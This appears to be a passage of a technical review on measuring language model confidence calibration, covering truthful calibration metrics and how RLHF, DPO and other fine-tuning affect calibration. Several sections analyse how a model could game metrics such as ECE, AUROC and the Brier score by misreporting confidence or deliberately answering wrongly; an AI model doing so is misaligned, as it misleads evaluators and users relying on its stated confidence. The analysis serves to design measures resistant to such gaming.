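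The comparison favors the probe, which was trained on graded answers of the same kind, while the self-score had no training. It also involves only one small model, and a larger one might rate its own answers better. On six question sets outside the probe's training data, the model's accuracy fell to 65%. With new cut-offs chosen for those questions, the probe's coverage at the 95% target fell to 20.7%, while no other method exceeded 0.4%.

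## Which calibration measures can be improved by misreporting?

The self-score in Alves and Vermeersch's test had a fairly low expected calibration error (ECE) even though it gave nearly every answer the same number. A model could get a low ECE this way on purpose. On the four reporters' 100 answers, the honest reporter and the base-rate reporter both have an ECE of 0, the latter because 75% of its answers were right and it reported 0.75 each time. The always-certain reporter has an ECE of 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24, and the inflated reporter has 0.17. ECE detects both kinds of overconfidence, but it doesn't measure resolution, which is how well the reports separate easy questions from hard ones.

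The honest reporter ties only because exactly 45 easy and 30 hard answers happened to be right. On a new batch of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, chance would raise both reporters' ECE, just as it raises the reliability term. The honest reporter has two groups of 50 answers, while the base-rate reporter has one group of 100, whose accuracy varies less. The honest reporter's ECE would average about 0.044 and the base-rate reporter's about 0.032. A model that knew which questions were hard would therefore get a better expected score by reporting the base rate for every question.

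### How much an honest model can lose

The difference can be much larger. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each answer's true chance of being right is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3, and an honest model reports it exactly. No two reports are the same, so without bins each answer forms its own group, with an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Every report is at least 1/3 away from both, so the honest model's ECE is at least 1/3 however many questions it answers, and it averages about 0.48.

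If a model always reports 0.5, all its answers fall into one large group. Its ECE averages about 0.04 on 100 answers and 0.004 on 10,000. Even a slightly miscalibrated model that always reports 0.51 has a lower ECE than the honest model.

Binning reduces the honest model's disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with n answers spread over m bins, the honest model's error is on the order of √(m/n), compared with 1/√n for a constant report, which puts every answer in one bin. With ten bins, the honest model's error is about three times as large. If we divide the range from 1/3 to 2/3 into ten bins, 100 answers give the honest model an average ECE of about 0.12, against 0.04 for a constant report of 0.5. More answers shrink both errors but leave their ratio about the same.

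Hartline and colleagues also prove that if a model replaces each of its reports with the average of them all, its calibration error never rises, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, with or without bins, and for two newer measures that don't use bins. Smooth calibration error measures gradual patterns in the gaps between reports and outcomes, and distance to calibration measures how far the reports would have to move to become calibrated.

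For ECE the proof takes one line. If group k has a share wₖ of the answers, confidence qₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

Σ wₖ|qₖ − aₖ| ≥ |Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)| = |average confidence − overall accuracy|.

The left side is the original ECE, and the right side is the ECE of the constant report. Averaging can lower ECE because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The reporter with swapped labels gives 0.60 to easy answers and 0.90 to hard ones, and its ECE is 0.30. If it reported its average, 0.75, on everything, its ECE would fall to 0, and nobody could see that it had confused easy questions with hard ones.

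A model can improve its score on some calibration measures by misreporting its confidence, even if it doesn't know any outcomes. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a doctor who estimates tumor risks. If a hospital graded the doctor with one of these measures, the doctor could look better calibrated by reporting risks that differ from their real assessment, which would make the reported risks less trustworthy.

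### The averaged two-bin error

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected value on a finite sample. They also want the error on large samples to approach zero for calibrated reports (completeness) but not for miscalibrated ones (soundness). The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because the honest reporter would still score about 0.165 after a million answers. None of the existing measures reviewed in the paper had all three properties.

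Hartline and colleagues found one that does, for tests in which the model gives all its reports before seeing any outcomes. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error. For n answers, the evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Pick a cut-off between 0 and 1, and put the answers into two bins, one for reports below the cut-off and one for the rest.
2. In each bin, add up report minus outcome for every answer, and square the total.
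3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

Suppose a model gives two answers with true chances of 0.25 and 0.75, reports them honestly, and gets the first wrong and the second right. A cut-off between 0.25 and 0.75 puts the answers in separate bins with totals of 0.25 and −0.25, and step 3 gives (0.0625 + 0.0625)/4 = 0.03125. Any other cut-off puts both answers in one bin, where the total is 0. Half of all cut-offs separate the answers, so the error is half of 0.03125, or about 0.0156.

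A constant report of 0.5 would have scored 0 on those outcomes, but it does worse when both answers are right or both are wrong. Over all four outcomes, honest and constant reports have the same expected error, 0.094. Under smooth calibration error, the honest reports have an expected error of 0.234 and the constant ones 0.188.

To see why the new measure is truthful, let rᵢ be the report on answer i, pᵢ its true chance of being right and yᵢ the outcome. If the outcomes are independent, the expected squared total in one bin is

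E[(Σ(rᵢ − yᵢ))²] = (Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ))² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term comes from misreporting and the second from chance. The chance terms from the two bins add up to the same total however the reports divide the n answers between them. The reports can therefore change only the first term, which is zero for honest reports and never negative.

Murphy's reliability term also squares the gaps, but it divides each bin's squared total by the number of answers in the bin. Each bin then adds about the same amount of chance error regardless of its size, so a model can lower its expected error by using fewer bins. On a new batch, the base-rate reporter's reliability term would average half the honest reporter's. Dividing by bin size doesn't create this incentive if every bin holds the same number of answers. An evaluator can get a truthful measure by sorting the answers by confidence, breaking ties at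 random, cutting the list into equal bins and squaring the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues already use bins with equal numbers of answers, so the change would be small.

A measure that puts every answer in a single bin would be truthful too, but overconfidence on some answers could cancel underconfidence on others. Averaging over every cut-off prevents such cancellation from hiding a model's miscalibration on a large sample.

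The table shows the four reporters' ECE on the original answers and the average ECE each would get on new batches with the same mix of questions.

| Reporter | ECE, original answers | Average ECE, new answers | Average two-bin error, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.044 | 0.0017 |
| Always-certain | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.0593 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0.032 | 0.0017 |
| Inflated | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.0290 |

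The base-rate reporter no longer beats the honest one, but it still ties. Truthfulness removes the gain from misreporting without paying for information.

The tie breaks if the evaluator draws the questions at random, so the number of hard ones varies. Hartline and colleagues show that a calibrated model's expected two-bin error is then its expected Brier score divided by the number of answers. For 100 answers, that is 0.00165 for the honest reporter and 0.00188 for the base-rate reporter. But the base-rate reporter's result typically varies by about 0.0027 from one test to the next, so it could easily score better than the honest reporter on a single test.

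The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the many benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage, because one misunderstanding can cause several errors at once.

### When the model also chooses the answer

So far the answers have been fixed, but a language model also chooses its answer, which gives it another way to improve its score. Suppose a question has four options whose chances of being right are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. If the model picks the first and reports 0.5, the chance term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it picks the second and reports just over 0.25, the chance term is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The second choice has the lower term and so the better calibration score, even though its answer is half as likely to be right.

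Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n, to the truthful measure. For an honest report on an answer with chance q of being correct, the contribution changes from q(1 − q) to q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q². This falls as q rises, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting that answer's real chance of being correct. Subtracting the Brier score from correctness, as described earlier, works the same way, since an honest report scores q² on average. The added term is at most 1/n, so it hardly affects the measured calibration on a large test.

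They also construct truthful measures for models that give a probability to every option. One version checks each option separately, for example by testing whether option B is right 30% of the time when the model gives it a 30% probability. This stops the model from choosing which probability the evaluator checks.

### Forecasts made one at a time

Weather forecasters see yesterday's weather before they forecast today's, so they can use later forecasts to make up for earlier bad luck. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of three equal blocks. The outcomes are fair coin flips in the first block, all 0 in the second, and all 1 in the third.

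Suppose each block has 100 outcomes and the coin comes up 1 on 54 flips. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 for the first block, 0 for the second and 1 for the third, and gets an ECE of 0.013, all from the coin flips. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 on the flips but then reports 0.5 on eight outcomes that are certain to be 0. Now 54 of the 108 outcomes given 0.5 are 1s, so the ECE is exactly 0, although eight of the forecasts were deliberately wrong.

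No measure can completely prevent this. Gokul and colleagues prove that a measure for sequential forecasts cannot be exactly truthful, complete and sound, even if the outcomes are independent. To see the difficulty, suppose a forecaster predicts n coin flips followed by n outcomes that are certain to be 1. Very occasionally, every flip comes up 0. If the forecaster then switches honestly to reporting 1, the record shows n reports of 0.5 that were all followed by 0, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster keeps reporting 0.5, exactly half the outcomes are 1s and the record looks perfect. A measure that looks only at the record has to prefer the dishonest one. (The full proof also covers measures that depend on the order of the forecasts.)

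The practical damage can be very small, because such histories are rare. Haghtalab and colleagues had already constructed a measure that averages smooth calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts. A forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so misreporting to repair them helps much less, and honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the best possible strategy. Gokul and colleagues bring that factor very close to 1 for long sequences by subtracting an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and adding a small Brier term.

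In most tests, a language model answers each question separately and isn't shown the correct answers between questions, so the batch result applies. The sequential problem would arise if the model were shown the outcomes of its earlier forecasts.

### Choosing the bins

Calibration scores can also mislead when nobody is trying to game them. ECE, for example, depends on where the evaluator puts the bin edges. The reporter with swapped labels has an ECE of 0.30 with ten bins but 0 with a single bin from 0.5 to 1.

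Changing the number of bins can even reverse a comparison. Lu and colleagues saved image classifiers at many points during training, recalibrated them, and tested them on 5,000 images from 100 categories. Under the usual measure of confidence calibration, the relationship between calibration and accuracy flipped when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000. With 2,000 bins, each holds only 2.5 images on average, so chance has a large effect. Under their truthful measures, more accurate classifiers had lower calibration error with either number of bins.

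Some of that stability comes from the measure itself, because the truthful error of a well-calibrated model is essentially a proper score divided by n, and proper scores usually improve with accuracy. Lu and colleagues also caution that their ranking guarantees apply only to models already close to calibrated, and they name fine-tuned language models as a case where the guarantees may fail.

### High accuracy can hide overconfidence

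When a model is nearly always right, its confidence on its few errors has little effect on an average. Suppose a model reports 0.99 on 950 answers, and 99% of them are right. On another 50 it reports 0.90, but only half are right. The gap is 40 points on the answers where a warning would be most useful, but those answers are 5% of the total, so the ECE is 0.02.

Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026), in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, found this problem in language models they had fine-tuned to classify texts. The models were more accurate than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that tends to be well calibrated, but were markedly overconfident. They still sometimes scored better than logistic regression on ECE and the Brier score. The researchers propose a Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence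 bin. By this measure, the models' calibration was much poorer.

Balancing a score, so that right and wrong answers get equal total weight, is useful for examining a model's errors but risky as a target. Under this weighting, a constant report q has a mean squared error of ½(1 − q)² + ½q², which is lowest at q = 0.5. A model that was right 98% of the time but couldn't tell which answers were wrong would then do best by reporting 50% confidence in every answer.

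Higher accuracy can also lower ECE by itself, as it does the reliability term. If two models always report 100%, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.40. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning. Larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in ECE (the correlation was −0.67 over 40 comparisons). They tried three ways of removing the effect:

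- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the total.
- They gave one model's right and wrong answers different weights, so that its weighted accuracy matched the other model's.
- They had both models rate the same pool of answers.

The model with the better raw score often had the worse score after these adjustments. Yang and colleagues counted 265 such reversals across their models, question sets and measures.

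But the second adjustment can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose we compare the honest reporter, which is right 75% of the time, with a model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5. Both have an ECE of 0. To lower the honest reporter's accuracy to 50%, we have to give each wrong answer three times the weight of each right one. Its weighted accuracy becomes 75% on the easy questions and 33% on the hard ones, but it still reports 0.90 and 0.60, so its ECE rises to 0.22. The first adjustment carries a similar risk because it also selects questions by their outcomes. The third avoids this risk, but it tests how well models judge a given answer, which may differ from how well they judge their own.

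The right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone who relies on the reported numbers is misled less by the model with the ECE of 0.20, but someone studying whether models have learned to express doubt should not count that difference in its favor.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel

The LifeEval test shows how much an average overconfidence score can hide. The eleven models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions. On the easiest, where a guess at someone's age at death could be off by 20 years and still count as correct, they reported 80.5% confidence when the true figure was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, but later changed LifeEval's scoring to use the true probabilities from the life tables.

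Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes. LifeEval is a clean test because the difficulty comes from the life tables and the prompt states the allowed error, so the models had the information they needed to adjust their confidence.

The table shows six of the models. The last column is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 1 means confidence did not fall, on average, as the questions got harder, and 0 means it fell as much as it should have.

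| Model | Average overconfidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.042 | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-o3 | −0.001 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.028 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | +0.052 | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.115 | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | +0.267 | 0.267 | 1.00 |

GPT-o3's average overconfidence is almost zero, but its ECE is higher because some errors canceled in the average. ECE can also miss canceling errors, because it groups answers by confidence and not by difficulty. Haiku's confidence hardly varied with difficulty, so hard and easy questions ended up in the same bins, and its ECE is no higher than its average overconfidence. At the extreme, a model that always reported 0.54, close to the typical success rate, would have an ECE near zero, even though it would be overconfident by about 44 points on the hardest questions and underconfident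 by about 38 on the easiest.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out across different tests. Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident by 26 points on law school logic problems and underconfident by 16 on SAT reading questions. A benchmark that gave the two equal weight would show overconfidence of only 5 points.

Some models may have done well on LifeEval because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the responses for specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in 22% of all responses, with a rate of 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for GPT-4o. The hard-easy effect remained when they dropped every response with any sign of table values. But that left only 35 to 45 responses each for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, too few to show whether these models would be as well calibrated without the tables.

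### AUROC ignores inflation

Unlike ECE, AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so inflating them without changing that order doesn't change the score. The honest and inflated reporters therefore both score 0.70. A reporter that gave 0.99 to easy answers and 0.98 to hard ones would also score 0.70, although its ECE would be 0.235 and every wrong answer would carry at least 98% confidence. Machine-learning researchers rely heavily on AUROC, which was one of the two dominant measures, along with accuracy, in the survey by Flores and colleagues.

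For a fixed set of answers, misreporting can't raise the expected AUROC, because no ranking separates right answers from wrong ones better than ranking them by their true chances of being right. Giving every answer the same confidence, as the base-rate reporter does, reduces AUROC to 0.50. Publishing AUROC next to ECE would distinguish all four reporters on the original answers.

A model that can choose its answers could still improve its AUROC and Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the honest reporter deliberately answered all 50 hard questions wrongly and reported a confidence of 0 on each. Its AUROC would rise from 0.70 to 0.95, its ECE would stay at 0, and its Brier score would improve from 0.165 to 0.045, while its accuracy fell from 75% to 45%. Accuracy minus the Brier score would fall from 0.585 to 0.405, so training a model on that score would not reward this strategy.

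## What does fine-tuning do to a model's calibration?

Early studies suggested that base models are calibrated and that training on human feedback makes them overconfident. Later work explains much of this pattern, but it also shows that the effect depends on the training method and on the kind of confidence that researchers measure. If fine-tuning only inflates a model's confidence numbers, relabeling can repair them, as it could for the inflated reporter. But relabeling can't restore the resolution a model loses when fine-tuning makes its right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

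### The early findings

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest model's probabilities for the lettered options were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Larger models were better calibrated, and including worked examples in the prompt also helped. Calibration also depended on the question format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

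A brief additional experiment tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These models looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the problem. The adjustment divides the logarithm of each option's probability by a number T, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. With two options and T = 2.5, a confidence of 95% becomes 76%, and 99% becomes 86%.

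The same temperature worked on three sets of questions, so the fine-tuning had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence in much the same way on all of them. Changing the temperature relabels the confidence values without changing their order when there are two options, though the order can change slightly when there are more. Most of the visible damage was therefore in reliability. The experiment's only reported results are calibration curves, so we can't tell whether RLHF had also reduced resolution. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

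OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed a similar change in a much larger model. On multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The report's calibration plots became standard evidence that post-training harms calibration, but they too show only reliability.

Tian and colleagues (2023) instead asked RLHF models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, to state how likely their answers were to be right. The stated numbers were usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, which the researchers estimated from repeated samples when they couldn't access them directly. The ECE of the stated numbers was often about half as large. Both kinds of confidence came from models that had already gone through RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF improved the stated numbers.

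Base models can be poorly calibrated when asked about their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues showed base models their own answers and asked whether each was true or false. Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. Lin and colleagues had to fine-tune GPT-3 to get useful stated confidence from it. The claim that base models are calibrated therefore applies to the probabilities of their answers, not to what they write when asked how sure they are.

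### Why pretraining favors calibration

Pretraining minimizes the log score, which is strictly proper, so a model that minimized it perfectly would give every continuation its true probability. Real models fall far short of that and don't know most birthdays, for example, so it isn't obvious why their confidence should be accurate when their answers are not. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because a calibration gap is an unusually easy mistake to correct.

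Their argument concerns sampled confidence. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on replies that share the most common meaning, averaged over a large group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss without learning any new facts by making all the replies with that meaning slightly less likely.

To see how much it would gain, let q be the model's confidence and a its accuracy on these questions. Multiply the probability of every reply with the most common meaning by a factor s, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The expected loss changes by

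−a ln s + ln(sq + 1 − q).

At s = 1, before any change, the slope of this expression is q − a, the calibration gap. Reducing s slightly lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and raising it slightly does so if the model is underconfident. The loss is already at its lowest only when q = a. In the example, the best factor is about 0.64, which brings the confidence down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

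Kalai and colleagues use the same calculation in a simpler setting, where they rescale the probability of every text above a single probability cut-off. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The rest of their explanation is a conjecture, for which they have partial proofs. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Whether this improvement is easy depends on how much the model can predict about its own answer before it starts writing. A model produces one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it must adjust the probabilities of possible first tokens, such as "Paris", "It's" or "The". To do that, it must estimate how likely each opening is to lead to Paris. This is plausible for a question about the capital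 of France, but much less so for a long mathematics problem, where the model can't predict the final answer until it has done the working.

By this reasoning, base models that answer directly should be calibrated, but training that replaces the log penalty may break their calibration, and step-by-step reasoning may break it even in a base model.

The argument does not apply to stated confidence. When a percentage follows an answer in the pretraining text, the model lowers its loss by predicting that percentage. The percentage reflects the writer's confidence, which may not match the model's own chance of being right.

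### Why rewards and preferences lack this pressure

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log penalty, so it should also favor calibration, at least on questions similar to those in the fine-tuning data. Correctness-only training does not. Suppose that, given what a model has to go on, answer A has a 0.6 chance of being right and answer B has a 0.4 chance. If the model gives A with probability r and B otherwise, its expected reward is

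0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r.

The expected reward rises until r = 1, whereas the log penalty is lowest at r = 0.6. The reward therefore favors a model that always answers A. That model's answer probability and sampled confidence would both be 1, even though A has a 0.6 chance of being right. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They can also add a proper score for the model's stated confidence to the reward, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes.

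In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for each pair of a preferred and a rejected reply is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The margin m measures how much more training has raised the preferred reply's probability than the rejected one's. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out that the slope of this loss is negative at every margin. Increasing the margin therefore always lowers the loss, however large the margin already is.

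There is a limit if people disagree about the same pair. If 70% of them prefer one reply, the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.7. But that 0.7 is the chance that someone prefers the reply, which may differ greatly from the chance that it is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the related point that DPO fits the probabilities of preferences, not the probabilities of the outputs themselves.

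### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions on models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Five examples in the prompt showed the model whether to reply with a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. For each question, they drew 50 replies, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right. In total, they ran more than 650 evaluations.

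| | Short answer or sentence | Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

For base models that answered directly, calibration error was not visibly related to accuracy. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although they were much less accurate than the larger ones. That fits the explanation, which requires a model to predict its own answers but not to answer correctly.

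To separate the effects of different training methods, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with the log penalty, were better calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics because their most common answer was nearly always right, even when many replies disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 replies agree, the sampled confidence is 0.6, but the shared answer might be right almost every time. The underconfidence depends partly on whether the confidence describes the shared answer or a single reply. When the shared answer is right, a randomly chosen reply has a 60% chance of being correct, so 0.6 would be a fair confidence for that reply.

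Another experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers trained a small add-on to base versions of Qwen2.5 to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. In principle, a developer could use the add-on to anticipate calibration problems without an answer key. The evidence is a correlation on one set of school mathematics problems.

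All these results use SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages over nearby confidence values instead of sorting them into bins. Like ECE, it doesn't measure resolution, so these results can't show whether post-training reduced resolution. Cacioli's trivia results suggest that the reduction can be small, since the AUROC of Llama-3-8B's token probabilities was only slightly lower for the instruction-tuned version than for the base model.

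### Confident errors in the stages of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can track how each stage changes it. Huang and colleagues asked each version 22,267 factual questions and measured its confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They then counted the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

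| Stage | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49 | 0.28 | 95.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25 | 1.16 | 92.0% |
| DPO | 21.29 | 2.79 | 88.4% |
| Correctness-only training | 24.62 | 3.83 | 86.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. But confident correct answers also became almost four times as common, because every stage moved more answers of both kinds above the cut-off. The last column is a better guide to calibration. A calibrated model would get at least 95% of its answers above the cut-off right. The base model just meets that standard, and the final version misses it by at least 8.5 points.

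For these high-confidence answers, reliability therefore worsened at every stage, including supervised fine-tuning, even though that stage uses a proper loss. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues, who predict calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, but it shows that a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration on other questions.

These counts don't show whether training changed resolution, because they record only whether each answer's confidence is above 0.95. If training raised every confidence value using the same increasing function, more right and wrong answers would pass the cut-off, but their order would stay the same, and relabeling the confidence values could undo the change. Comparing the accuracy of the final model's 28% most confident answers with that of the base model's top 28% could show whether resolution changed, but the published counts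 don't allow that comparison.

A second series, based on Mistral-7B, shows how a single cut-off can mislead. The number of confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. It fell to 13 because the fine-tuned model had started to reply in whole sentences, not because it had become more cautious. Ordinary words such as "The" have many plausible alternatives, which lowers the average token probability. With a cut-off of 0.80, the fine-tuned model had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341).

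Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after tuning. The exact multiples are doubtful because the paper's tables are inconsistent. They list 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model on what should be the same questions, and they differ on whether its instruction-tuned version is more or less accurate. The increase itself is better supported than its size because it appears in every table.

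Some of the increase also comes from the chat format, the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Llama 3 8B had 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after tuning with the chat format, and 108 after tuning without it. Removing the format eliminated about 85% of the increase for this model, about two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B. The format therefore seems to matter at least as much as changes to the model's weights, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the weight changes account for most of the overconfidence. Even without the format, the tuned models had 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

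### Testing the unlimited margin

If DPO causes overconfidence by always rewarding a wider margin, more DPO should make the problem worse, and a cap on the margin should help. Huang and colleagues tested both ideas by training an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes through the same preference data. Their modified version of DPO stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin reaches a limit, which is lower when the original model was less certain.

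| | Confident errors after 1 pass | After 8 passes | ECE after 1 pass | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1,630 | 2,409 | 0.282 | 0.410 |
| DPO with a limit | 1,591 | 1,559 | 0.279 | 0.363 |

The limit prevented the growth in confident errors and kept accuracy at about 48%, while standard DPO reduced it to 43%. But ECE rose substantially even with the limit, so the unlimited margin explains only part of the miscalibration. Margins also did not keep growing when the researchers applied standard DPO to Qwen3-8B, so that problem isn't universal.

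Two other measurements suggest that some of the information needed for better confidence survives the training. The first uses the output probabilities of the instruction-tuned models. Among Qwen3-8B's answers with confidence of at least 0.95, 73.8% were right. Dropping the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy to 79.3%, so differences between values such as 0.96 and 0.999 still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The gain was smaller for Mistral-7B, from 74.6% to 77.7%.

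For the second measurement, Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states for 4,000 high-confidence answers, half of them correct. Near the end of the network, the probe's AUROC was 0.809 for the Mistral-7B base model and 0.804 after ten passes of standard DPO. The training made the model's output much less reliable without noticeably reducing the information a probe could find in its hidden states.

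### Three kinds of training on the same data

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one each with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Each version used the same 35,000 examples and number of training steps. The seven tasks included multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia.

They measured confidence in two ways. On the multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they used the chosen option's share of the total probability of all the options. On mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This second measure describes the model's judgment of a finished answer, not the chance of producing it.

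For every task, the paper divides the answers into ten equal groups and gives each group's accuracy and average confidence, which is enough to estimate Murphy's reliability and resolution terms. The last two columns show these estimates for the trivia questions, which the models answered without reference documents. The other columns are averages over all seven tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Trivia: reliability | Trivia: resolution |
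|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.036 | 0.100 |

ECE fell under both reinforcement learning and DPO, and on the trivia questions both of Murphy's terms improved. Xie and colleagues nonetheless summarize these results by saying that the two methods degraded the model's confidence. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't fully explain the result on the trivia questions, where accuracy hardly changed (from 54.2% to 54.4% after reinforcement learning).

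The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't measure what that training does to a calibrated model. It shows that a second round did not repair the damage to its calibration, while supervised fine-tuning largely did. The supervised version did better than the reinforcement-learning version on both reliability and resolution. Perfectly relabeling the reinforcement-learning version's confidence levels would reduce its reliability term to zero but leave its resolution at 0.105, below the supervised version's 0.128, so supervised fine-tuning provided more than relabeling could.

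The three methods used the same data but rewarded different things. The examples included the model's own right and wrong answers, labeled "Yes" or "No". Supervised fine-tuning applied the log penalty to these labels, so it trained the confidence number directly with a proper score. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for the correct word and 0 for the other, which is the same as grading agreement at a cut-off of one half. The best policy under that reward puts all its probability on "Yes" when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and on "No" otherwise.

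The trivia results after reinforcement learning look much like that policy. In the five least confident groups of answers, average confidence was between 0 and 0.011, but 14% to 44% of the answers were right. In the four most confident groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, but accuracy ranged from 79% to 96%. The model was therefore underconfident when its confidence was low and overconfident when it was high.

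DPO caused a clearer loss of ranking on some tasks. On school mathematics, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Relabeling the scores without changing their order can't repair this. The training pairs may have contributed, because the rejected reply for every mathematics and trivia question was an empty string. The model could learn to prefer a right answer to no answer without learning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

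Xie and colleagues also tested a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the supervised version, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searched. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

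### Confidence before and after reasoning

Models that reason step by step have a level of confidence at every point in their working, and training can affect these points differently. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One was the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The researchers trained the others from it on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

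- The supervised version learned from correct solutions written by a larger model.
- The reinforcement-learning version received a reward only for a right final answer.
- The distilled version wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token in them.

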